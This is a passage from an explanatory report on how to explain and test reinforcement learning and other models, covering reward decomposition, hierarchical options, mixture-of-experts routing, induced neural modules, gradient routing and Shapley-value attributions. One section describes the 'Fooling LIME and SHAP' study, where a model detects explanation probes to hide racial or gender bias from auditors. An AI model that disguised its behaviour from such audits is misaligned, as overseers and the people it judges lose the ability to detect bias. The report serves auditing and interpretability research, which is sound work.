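The shortened explanation is sometimes as long as the full one. If cutting saved only €4 in default losses, that would not exceed the drawbacks' total of €5, so the explanation would also need the €3 saving. It would need both drawbacks to show why the €4 saving is not enough, because the €4 of lost interest only equals that saving.

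A sufficient explanation can also leave out something that matters. Suppose the customer proves that the bank overestimated its saving on defaults by €3. The remaining €3 no longer outweighs the €5 of drawbacks, so she has refuted the reason in her letter. But without the full list, she cannot see that the system would still cut her limit, because the other €3 saving, which was missing from the letter, brings the total in favour of cutting to €6.

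The components show what the bank expects to gain or lose, but not which facts those expectations are based on. The reason given would be "smaller losses from default" in either case, whether the system relied on her late salary or on a stranger's unpaid loan. To find out which it was, the reviewer could change one fact in her file at a time and see how much the default component changes.

Designers also choose the components before training, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. An inspector can see the system favouring customers who pay late if the bank counts late fees as a separate component, but not if it combines them with interest, as in the table. A breakdown also cannot reveal a value that the designers left out of the reward, such as fairness.

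The total can also be split by time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a 2024 method that predicts each of the next n rewards separately. In the first card-limit example, the method would have shown two months of €20 profit followed by a €60 loss, giving the customer a forecast for specific months to dispute.

Developers can find faults in a reward by breaking down a system's decisions by reward term. Juozapaitis's team trained a system to land a simulated spacecraft, with 100 points for landing safely and a penalty of 100 for crashing. Smaller "shaping" terms, such as those for low speed and closeness to the pad, were meant to guide learning. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the shaping terms almost entirely determined the system's choices. The system landed safely, so developers could not have found this from its results alone.

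### Components that plan separately

A breakdown can mislead if each component's value depends on actions that the whole system will not take. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied systems in which each component learns its own action values and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. They showed that such a system behaves suboptimally if the components use Q-learning, a standard method that values an action by assuming the best action will follow. For a separately trained component, "best" means best for its own reward. Its values would therefore be correct only if it chose every later action, but the arbitrator chooses them.

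*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which a system can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay where it is, and the task ends when it reaches either goal. Suppose goal 1 is worth 10 only to the first component, goal 2 is worth 10 only to the second, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to either goal is then worth 10 in total. Staying put is worth 9 to each component, because each component's value is calculated as if the system will go to that component's goal next. Staying therefore has a higher total, 18, so the system stays put at every step and never earns any reward.

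The breakdown's explanation for this choice would be that waiting is worth 9 towards each goal. The system did add up those numbers, so the explanation describes the calculation accurately, but it misstates what waiting will achieve. A bank's system could fail in the same way if one component's values depended on raising a customer's limit next month and another's depended on cutting it.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found the fault using a small game called Cliffworld. Their agent with separately trained components stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Its chart showed extra gold for every move except the one that would have collected the treasure, because the gold component's values included gold from a later trip that the agent never made.

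The remedy is to train all the components on the same future actions:

| Method | A component's value moves towards its immediate reward plus γ times |
|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning | its own highest value in the next situation |
| Sarsa | its value for the action the whole system takes next |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | its value for the next action with the highest total across components |

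Sarsa is an "on-policy" method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the system is following. Russell and Zimdars showed that when each component uses Sarsa, the resulting policy is globally optimal. In the example with two goals, the value of staying put falls towards 0 for both components as long as the system earns nothing by waiting. Once the system settles on goal 1, waiting one step is worth 9 to the first component and 0 to the second, which is less in total than the 10 for going there at once.

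On-policy values can be misleading if a system explores during training but not after deployment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used Sarsa to train a game-playing agent that sometimes attacked its own allies at random during training. The finished agent appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Yet the breakdown of its values still showed large expected penalties for harming allies, even for many attacks on enemies. Similarly, if a bank switched off exploration after training, the forecasts it gave customers could include the effects of random cuts it no longer made.

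drQ avoids this by valuing the policy that the system will follow without exploration. Juozapaitis's team proved that it converges to the right policy and the right component values when the system stores a separate value for every action in every situation. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the network version came very close to the correct values in Cliffworld. An inspector who receives a breakdown should therefore ask which method the developer used, since the chart looks the same in all three cases.

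### What people learn from a breakdown

Anderson and colleagues tested these explanations on 124 students who had not studied AI. Everyone watched the agent choose what to attack at 14 points in a game. One group saw only the game. The others also saw bars for the reward components, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affected each component), or both. Afterwards the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

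People who saw the bars described the agent significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086), and only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. But the explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 points, the group that saw both predicted worst and the group that saw neither predicted best, apparently because some participants tried to use all the information at once. Only eight people noticed the exaggerated penalties for harming allies, and all of them had seen the bars.

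The breakdown let some people find a fault that people without it could not see, but most people who saw the breakdown still missed the fault. A bank that relied on its reviewers to notice such faults would need to train the reviewers or check the values in another way.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify what different agents valued most. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. Bars showing the reward components improved accuracy in both. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people answered correctly 44 to 55 per cent of the time with the bars, against 18 to 26 per cent with videos alone. People who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied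 than people who saw video summaries, so a bank could not rely on customers' satisfaction to judge which explanation they understood better.

The Pacman result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars also showed. Their agents also used the separate training that Juozapaitis's team considers unsound. Septon and colleagues argue that the bars reflect the agent's true policy because it learned the values in training. The bars do show how the agent calculated its choice, but the values may still be inaccurate forecasts.

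*xSRL* (2024) separates risk from other goals by showing one value for completing a task and another for danger. Its user studies recruited 270 people. To explain individual decisions, it selected the situations with the highest risk values. This focuses attention on danger, but the reader may never see a dangerous situation that the system wrongly gives a low risk value. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends reward decomposition with causal analysis.

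None of these studies asked people to contest a decision about themselves. A card customer has more reason to study the bars than someone watching Pacman does. But she also has to judge whether the bank's forecast is right, which is harder than identifying the system's priorities.

### When a sub-task's name can be trusted

Adding components' values together also requires the components to use comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written it, the agent that added the modules' values performed worse. When they replaced the sum with an arbitrator that learns which module should choose each move, the change of scale no longer reduced performance.

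This design also gives a simpler explanation: the wolf was close, so the module for avoiding wolves chose the move. The explanation does not show why the arbitrator chose that module, which depends on another reward that the designers had to write. In their experiment, the arbitrator earned 1 when the rabbit found food, 0.5 for each step in which the rabbit only avoided the wolf, and 0 when the rabbit met the wolf.

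Hierarchical policies extend the idea over time. The high-level controller usually hands the low-level one an "option", which Glanois and colleagues describe as a policy with conditions for starting and ending. Dietterich shows in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that such a hierarchy can be read both as a set of subroutines and as a sum of values. An inspector could thus see which sub-task the system was carrying out and how much of the expected reward came from it.

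Suppose the high-level controller of a driverless shuttle picks "stop at the crossing". That name reliably describes what the shuttle will do if the developer has defined what counts as stopping, rewarded the low-level controller for doing it, and tested that it does so on the roads where the shuttle will run. But if the developer rewarded both levels only for short journeys, the low-level controller might learn to roll slowly through the crossing. The command would still appear in the log as "stop at the crossing", because a programmer gave it that name.

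A simple test is to put the shuttle in the same simulated situation twice, once with the command "stop" and once with "proceed". If it behaves the same way both times, the command does not explain the behaviour. If it stops only when the command is "stop", that is some evidence that the label is accurate, though the controller might still fail in rain.

Some systems learn options that have no names. Bacon, Harb and Precup's option-critic method (2017) learns what each option does and when it ends. An analyst can watch option 3 and call it "overtaking", but nothing in training made it correspond to overtaking. Later researchers found that options learned this way tend to shrink to a single step unless the designers add a penalty for switching. When options are that short, the high-level choice reveals little more than the action itself.

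A subroutine's label can be correct and still leave out a reason for its choice. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, warn that a subroutine may behave suboptimally if it ignores what happens after it ends. For example, a delivery vehicle might have two ways out of a car park. The near exit takes one minute to reach and leads to a ten-minute drive, while the far exit takes three minutes and leads to a four-minute drive. A subroutine that minimised only the time to leave would choose the near exit, and the label "leaving the car park" would fully explain that choice, even though it wastes four minutes. One that also counted the later drive would choose the far exit, but the label would no longer explain why. Marthi and colleagues calculate the value of what happens after a subroutine ends from the values of higher-level tasks, and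 a log of those values could supply the missing reason.

Developers can now use language models to turn a written description of the desired behaviour into rewards. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) compared policies trained with hierarchical rewards made this way against policies trained with a single flat reward. Participants read the description, watched videos of the agents and rated how well the behaviour matched. In a kitchen task, sometimes only two of eight flat rewards produced a policy that could finish the job. Asking people to compare behaviour with a description is a sensible check on a label, but a few videos cannot show what the agent will do in other situations.

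### Experts that may not be specialists

A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. The output is a weighted sum:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output, which is zero for unused experts. Developers favour this design because the network can be large while each input uses only a small part of it. An inspector can log which experts ran and with what weights, but "expert" is an engineering term and does not imply that anyone assigned each sub-network a subject.

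Most of the evidence on what experts do comes from language models. In a 2024 paper, Mistral AI looked for experts that specialised by subject in Mixtral, its model with eight experts in each layer. It found that the router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style technical papers in much the same way. The router's choices were more clearly related to the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. Experts were more specialised in OLMoE, a model released later that year with 64 smaller experts per layer, and some handled scientific papers or code far more often than others.

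One reason for the weak match is that developers usually train the router to spread work evenly, so that no expert goes unused. A delivery vehicle might have eight experts, run one at a time, and do 60 per cent of its driving on motorways. A single motorway expert would then do nearly five times its even share of the work. Training would push the router to divide motorway driving among several experts, whether or not the division made sense to a person.

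The log also becomes hard to read in a large model. Mixtral uses two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, which allows 28 pairs per layer and more than 10⁴⁶ routes for each fragment of text.

Researchers have tried to design experts that people can understand. Monet (2025) uses about 262,000 very small experts per layer. It reports that switching off the experts associated with one subject removed knowledge of that subject while largely preserving other abilities. This is better evidence of what experts do than a label, because it shows what changes when they are missing. MoE-X, also from 2025, encourages experts to be sparsely active and was tested on chess as well as language.

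In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly used experts to improve performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding them helped larger networks play Atari games better. Their most successful version used "soft" routing, which gives each expert a blend of all parts of the input, so a log cannot show which part of the screen an expert handled. A bank or carmaker using such a network can start an investigation at the boundaries between experts, but finding out what each expert does takes the same experiments as for a network that was not designed in parts.

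## Can parts be found inside a trained network and tested?

A policy trained as a single network may not contain separate groups of neurons for an inspector to find. Golechha et al. (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models "highly unclusterable". According to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), standard training tends not to find modular solutions even when the task divides into parts. Some researchers therefore change the training so that separate parts form.

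Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this for reinforcement learning. They trained networks in a way that encouraged separate modules, used an algorithm to find the modules, and then damaged each one to see how the agent's behaviour changed. They used three small grid worlds:

- In "go to key", the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid.
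- In "dynamic obstacles", it must reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles.
- The third task is a three-dimensional version of the second, on a 3×3×2 grid.

The policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its inputs were the positions of objects relative to the agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate. An episode failed if the agent hit an obstacle, reached the wrong key or took more than 100 steps.

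### Making modules form

Soligo and her co-authors placed each neuron on an imaginary map, with one row per layer, so that every connection had a length. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ Σ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and dₛ is a constant equal to 0.95. A connection of weight 1 that runs straight to the next row has length 1 and a penalty of log 1.05, or about 0.05. One that also crosses the full width of the map has length √2 and a penalty of about 0.38, nearly eight times as much. The logarithm gives one strong connection a smaller penalty than two weaker ones with the same total weight, which favors removing connections altogether during training.

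The paper gives the length as √((xⱼ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ + yⱼ)²), where x is a neuron's position in its row and y is the row number. The standard formula subtracts the y values, and the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper also gives the range of lengths as 1 to √2, which requires a minus. With the plus sign, the two connections above would have penalties of 1.62 and 1.64 if they ran from row 2 to row 3, so length would hardly affect the penalty.

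During training, the program also tried swapping the positions of the most strongly connected neurons within each row, and kept the swaps that reduced the penalty most. A swap shortens important connections without changing what the network calculates, so training can keep those connections with a smaller penalty.

As the penalty grew, the later layers separated first, while the modules still shared inputs in the first layer. Each module came to handle movement along one axis. For example, the horizontal coordinates were next to the left and right actions. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key because both needed it.

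At the point where modules emerged, returns had fallen by an average of 11.4 per cent in dynamic obstacles, 12.5 per cent in its 3D version and 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer, but the finished networks had at least roughly 90 per cent fewer parameters.

More worryingly, as the penalties grew stronger, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, until they used only the goal's. A driverless shuttle's network trained this way might become easy to interpret partly because it no longer used information about pedestrians. The developer would have to repeat the safety tests on the simplified network, since results from the original would not apply to it.

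Grid worlds are also a favourable case for finding separate parts. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* argues that networks separate two sources of information when the combinations in the data are spread widely enough. On a grid, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one. A bank may have few customers with both a high income and heavy card debt, so its network might never separate income from debt.

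### Finding the boundaries

To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started from the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in a network, such as groups of friends. It looks for groups whose members are more strongly linked to one another than expected by chance. The algorithm works poorly on layered neural networks. Neurons connect only to adjacent layers and one input may feed many neurons, so the algorithm tends to split a module that runs from input to output into several pieces.

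The researchers therefore left the inputs out at first, then assigned each to the group it was most strongly connected to. Next they merged neighbouring groups for as long as this improved the sum of two scores. The first is isolation:

I(C) = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

W_int is the total size of the weights inside group C, and W_ext is the total size of the weights that cross its boundary. A group with W_int = 18 and W_ext = 2 scores 0.9. The network's score is the average over its groups. If there is only one group, the score is set to 0, because a group with nothing outside it would otherwise score 1.

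The second score measures whether the wiring matches the network's activity. The researchers recorded the neurons' activity over 10,000 episodes, grouped neurons that tended to be active together, and compared these groups with those they had found from the weights. They used the adjusted Rand index, which counts how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of neurons belongs together and then corrects for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected at random.

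The printed formula for this index is wrong too. It divides by zero when two groupings are identical, whereas the standard formula in Gates and Ahn (2017), *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, gives a score of 1. For groups of realistic size, the printed formula would give large negative numbers. The paper's reported scores are all positive, so the researchers probably used the standard formula.

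Under the strongest penalty in the main comparison, the ordinary Louvain algorithm averaged 0.80 for isolation and 0.38 for agreement, while the modified method averaged 0.95 and 0.83. Under the weakest penalty, the modified method scored 0.78 for isolation and 0.24 for agreement. Its groups looked fairly separate in the wiring but corresponded poorly to the neurons that were active together.

These scores are limited evidence that the method finds real modules, because it searches for the grouping that maximises them. Gates and Ahn note that the usual correction for chance agreement between groupings assumes a fixed number and size of groups, and that a different assumption can change which groupings look most alike. The Louvain algorithm chooses both, so small differences in agreement mean little.

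Isolation alone can also be misleading. When Soligo and colleagues set dₛ to 1, which removed the penalty on straight connections, isolation was high but agreement never exceeded 0.3. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, likewise found that modular structure does not in general guarantee specialised functions in a simple artificial network.

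### Switching modules off

The researchers then tested the modules by changing weights in the trained networks. To disable a module, they set all its weights to −50. To reverse it, they flipped the sign of every weight. They ran each altered network for 10,000 episodes and counted the moves in each direction and their outcomes. These are some of the results for disabled modules:

| Network | Disabled module | Share of moves along that axis | Episodes that succeeded |
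|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 77% → 40% |
| Key task, strong penalty | Up/down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 94% → 35% |
| Key task, weak penalty | Up/down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 99% → 40% |
| Key task, weak penalty | Left/right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 99% → 16% |

In the strongly penalised key network, disabling the up/down module cut up/down moves by 95 per cent. In the weakly penalised one, the paper reports that disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91 per cent, while disabling the other cut moves along its axis by only 42 per cent, though the paper's own figures work out at about 90 and 44. Disabling the second module nevertheless did the most damage in the table. The agent still moved left and right but almost never reached the key.

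Reversing a module usually did more harm than disabling it. For up/down moves in the strongly penalised network, Soligo and colleagues report that the ratio of successes to failures was 37:1 in the intact network, 9:1 with the up/down module disabled and 1:103 with it reversed. Most failures with the module reversed were probably time-outs by an agent pacing up and down, rather than heading for the wrong key, because episodes grew from under three moves on average to about 80, close to the limit of 100. The figure of 103 is imprecise because it comes from a success rate rounded to 0.01 per cent, and the true number could be from about 70 to 200.

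The researchers also report that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules still made sound decisions. For the first network in the table, that proportion fell from about 9 per cent to 2.4 per cent. But the agent made about 25 moves per episode instead of fewer than three, and it failed in 60 per cent of episodes instead of 23 per cent. Shuttle passengers would care more about collisions per journey than per move, and at least a third of the episodes must have ended in a collision, because the average episode was too short for more than a quarter to have been time-outs.

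### What a diagram cannot show

A diagram of a network shows which connections exist and how strong they are, but not what difference they make. In some of the key-task networks, the agent could still take an action that had lost all its connections, though someone looking at the diagram might conclude otherwise. The agent picks the action with a relatively high score, and an unconnected action keeps a constant score that is sometimes higher than the others.

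Patterns of activity can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a group of neurons in the bank's network is active whenever a customer's salary arrives late, and the system often cuts limits in the same months. The group might cause the cuts, or it might only register late salaries while the cuts depend on something else, such as the customer's rising balance. If an analyst switches the group off, keeps the customer files the same and sees fewer cuts, the group must have had some effect on the decisions.

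This is causal evidence that the network's behaviour depended on the group, but it does not show that the group does only what its label suggests. In the grid worlds, the result was also partly built into the test. The left/right module contains the outputs for moving left and right, so pushing its weights far down will tend to suppress those moves whatever else the module does. A fairer test would compare this with damage to a randomly chosen group of the same size. Hod and colleagues used random sets of neurons in 2022 to test whether clusters were more coherent than chance, but the grid-world intervention results include no random group.

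A weight of −50 is also far outside the range that a network normally learns. The damage mostly stays in one place in a small network with nearly separate modules, but in a larger network the altered module may send extreme signals to parts that never received them in training, which may cause those parts to fail too. If an analyst made this change to the part of a bank's network that handles income, the system might cut everyone's limit, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the part's job was to cut limits. Soligo and colleagues accept that changing activations may give better insight than changing weights, particularly in complex networks where the rest of the system needs a module's output to stay within its usual range.

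Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, provide a good example of two tests giving different results. They trained 240 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. These were either networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses or simpler versions of those networks. Each had a controller, two modules for actions and two "latent" modules with no assigned task. In a preregistered test, the team damaged the latent modules either by cutting only their outgoing connections or by disconnecting them completely.

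In one set of 20 networks, cutting the latent modules' outgoing connections raised the median return by 2, while disconnecting the modules completely lowered it by 112. The first result suggests that the modules did nothing, but the second suggests that they were important. Ramavarapu and colleagues explain that the modules had been absorbing part of the controller's signal, so disconnecting them completely sent the whole signal to the action modules, which had learned to work with only part of it.

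In another set, cutting the output of one latent module lowered the return by 77 and cutting the other's lowered it by 117, but cutting both lowered it by only 3. The two outputs apparently balanced each other. An inspector who tested modules one at a time would have thought both essential, although the networks worked about as well without either output.

### The flaw in the Pong agent

Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent received six numbers: the vertical positions of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in each direction. Since a paddle moves along only one axis, the network formed a single module. It could win every point with 37 parameters, few enough for a person to read, instead of the usual 435.

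The researchers saw that the network still had strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent was programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle's position indicated where the ball was. Delfosse and colleagues had found the same weakness in Pong agents in 2024. An agent that depends on this clue could fail against an opponent that moves differently, and no one could tell this from its perfect score.

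The researchers then removed the opponent's position from the inputs and trained new agents, which therefore cannot depend on it. Over a range of penalties, the new agents could still win every game, although their scores varied more at low penalties.

This is the most practical result in the study, but it came from reading a diagram, not from damaging a module. It shows that the game can be won without the clue, but not how much the original agent relied on it. A simple test of that reliance would be to change the opponent's reported position without moving the ball, and count how often the agent chose a different move. The project page for *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, which describes an early version of the Pong experiment, listed removing input connections, particularly those for the opponent's position, as future work.

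A bank could look for similar shortcuts. If its network had strong connections from a customer's postcode, staff would have reason to test whether the network was using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. This works only if the inputs have clear meanings, like the six numbers in Pong. In a network that works from camera images, staff would learn very little by finding a strong connection from one pixel.

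### Deciding in advance what goes where

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose in advance where a network learns something, instead of letting modules form and then finding out what they do. Developers choose a region of the network and decide which training examples may change it. In ordinary training, the corrections from each example can adjust weights anywhere in the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections so that the network learns from the chosen examples mainly in the chosen region. Developers can later delete that region to remove what the network learned there.

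The examples need not cover everything the developers want to isolate. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a language model's internal signal. Related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position. The researchers call this absorption, and it matters because developers can rarely label every example of an unwanted behaviour.

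They also trained an agent to move around a grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts, and routed the behaviour for each to a different module. Disabling the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels. That network had 273,000 parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning in models with 8 billion parameters.

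Gradient routing requires developers to know what they are looking for. If a bank suspected that its system was learning to profit from late fees, it could route accounts with late fees to one region, delete the region after training and see what changed. It would not have routed those accounts if nobody had thought of late fees. Developers can use the penalty on long connections without suspecting anything specific, but the modules it produces may not correspond to anything the bank wants to know.

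### Other tests of trained networks

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the grid-world study as of November 2026. The nearest support for its first step comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five related arithmetic tasks with a penalty that encouraged fewer connections, regardless of length. They silenced each weight in turn to see which tasks it affected, then silenced all but the weights that mattered most for one task. The reduced network still performed that task well but did worse on the others.

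If disabling a module removes an ability, the network needed that module, but this does not show that the module is enough by itself. To test that, everything else is silenced to see whether the ability survives. A bank's network might need its default-prediction module to decide on a limit, but that module would not be enough because the decision also depends on expected revenue.

Shi and colleagues found that specialisation was strongest in the deepest layer, while earlier layers still served several tasks. On their scale from shared to specialised, the deepest layer scored 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. In the grid-world networks, too, the first layer kept sharing inputs longest. An inspector may therefore find separate modules near the output but not in the layers that first process a customer's data.

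Some of what people most want to know about a policy may not be in any one module. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers that could read from the agent's internal activity, square by square, where it was going to move and push boxes. When they changed this activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in the chess network Leela, whose activity contained information about good moves two turns ahead.

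Both teams changed the network's activity while it ran, without changing its weights, which avoids much of the damage that a weight of −50 can do. Their results also suggest that an inspector may be able to read some of a system's forecasts directly. A Sokoban plan is easy to check because anyone can watch where the boxes go. But if a bank found a forecast of how customers would manage their existing limits, it could check the forecast only for customers whose limits it had kept.

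## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

The bank might tell its customer that her late salary counted most towards the cut. She cannot check this, and if software chose the reason, the reviewer may not be able to either. Software that ranks inputs by influence usually calculates Shapley values, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls the "de facto standard" for the task.

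### Dividing one output among its inputs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 as a fair way for a group to share what its members had earned together. In a model, the inputs are the members and the output is what they share. Each input gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

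Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

A model cannot run with blanks, so the software fills in missing inputs from a reference case, or baseline. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from two inputs:

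| Salary | 30% of limit in use | 70% in use | 85% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Late | 8% | 22% | 26% |

The customer's salary was late and she uses 85 per cent of her credit limit, so her risk is 26 per cent. The baseline is a customer whose salary came on time and who uses 30 per cent of the limit, with a risk of 4 per cent. Adding the late salary first raises the risk from 4 to 8 per cent, and adding it second raises it from 14 to 26, so its contribution is the average of 4 and 12, or 8 points. The contribution of her credit use is the average of 10 and 18, or 14 points. Together they account for all 22 points between her risk and the baseline's.

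With a baseline customer who uses 70 per cent, the late salary gets 11 points and her use of credit only 3. The main reason has changed, although the customer and the model are the same. Both calculations are correct, because a Shapley value explains an output only relative to a baseline, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out. A letter that ranks the reasons without stating the baseline is therefore incomplete. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input, and even the direction of an input's effect, can also depend on whether the software explains a probability or the accept-or-reject decision.

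Developers must also decide whether the values they fill in have to fit the known ones. Suppose a model reads income but not postcode, and everyone in a given postcode earns the same. If the software fills in a missing income from people in the same postcode, the postcode alone reproduces the output, so the two inputs share the credit equally. If it fills in the income from the whole population, the postcode gets no credit. A regulator asking whether the model reads postcodes needs the second method, although it can test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

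Shapley proved that only one way of sharing a joint payoff satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. But as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains, there are many ways to turn a model into a sharing problem, so the proof does not single out one true explanation of the model.

### A policy's actions and its results

For a system trained by reinforcement learning, an analyst can divide either the probability of an action or the reward the system can expect. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right, and the vehicle turns right.

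Suppose the vehicle follows any arrow it detects and otherwise picks a direction at random. An arrow pointing right raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the arrow's direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If the vehicle could also recognise the junction from the distance, either input alone would be enough, and each would get 0.25.

The vehicle loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for arriving. From the first junction it will earn 8 points whichever way it turns, because both routes are equally long. The arrow's Shapley value for expected reward is therefore 0, even though the arrow determined the turn. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The vehicle earns 9 points with the arrow and an average of 4 without it, so the arrow has a Shapley value of 5 there.

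The same difference could matter to the card customer. If keeping her limit and cutting it have almost the same expected profit, her late salary might be enough to make the system cut it. "Your late salary caused the cut" would then be true, but a chart of expected profit would help her far more in a complaint, because it would show that the bank had taken away €2,500 of credit for an expected gain of a few cents.

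Analysts can also apply Shapley values to the system's forecast of its reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that the resulting values explain the forecast, not the system's performance. For example, the distance on a sign helps predict how many points the vehicle will earn, even if the vehicle ignores distances when it steers.

### A biased model with a clean explanation

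LIME and SHAP, the two attribution tools from the earlier loan examples, both feed a model altered versions of a real record. Many of these altered records don't resemble any real person's, and software can learn to recognise them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this difference to hide a model's bias. From the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that based its predictions on race alone. They then built a disguised version that used race for real records but switched to a meaningless feature when it detected an altered one.

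LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP ranked a feature other than race first for 84 per cent of them. In a repeat of the experiment with German credit data and a model that decided by gender, the attack succeeded for 91 per cent of people with LIME and 85 per cent with SHAP. However, the model disguised against SHAP agreed with the original on only 91 per cent of the Florida test records and 80 per cent of the German ones.

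An auditor could have caught the bias by ignoring the explanations and comparing the model's decisions for Black and white defendants, because the model still used race on most real records. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that such "fairwashing" remains possible even when the predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model.

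*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this kind of attack to test whether it could be detected. The paper reports that its own measure, AXE, always scored correct explanations above manipulated ones, while another measure sometimes failed to. Unlike the researchers, a regulator usually would not know which attack to look for.

### One customer, several explanations

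Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent said they met such conflicts in their daily work. The team also compared six explanation methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlations between the methods' rankings were below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

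That paper also defends the methods. Many of them calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. The two baselines in the credit example gave opposite rankings, and neither was wrong. Analysts should therefore check that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before they treat a disagreement as a fault.

This defence does not help when one method gives different answers on different runs. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and 20 inputs form more than a million combinations. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the combinations, so the answer depends partly on the sample.

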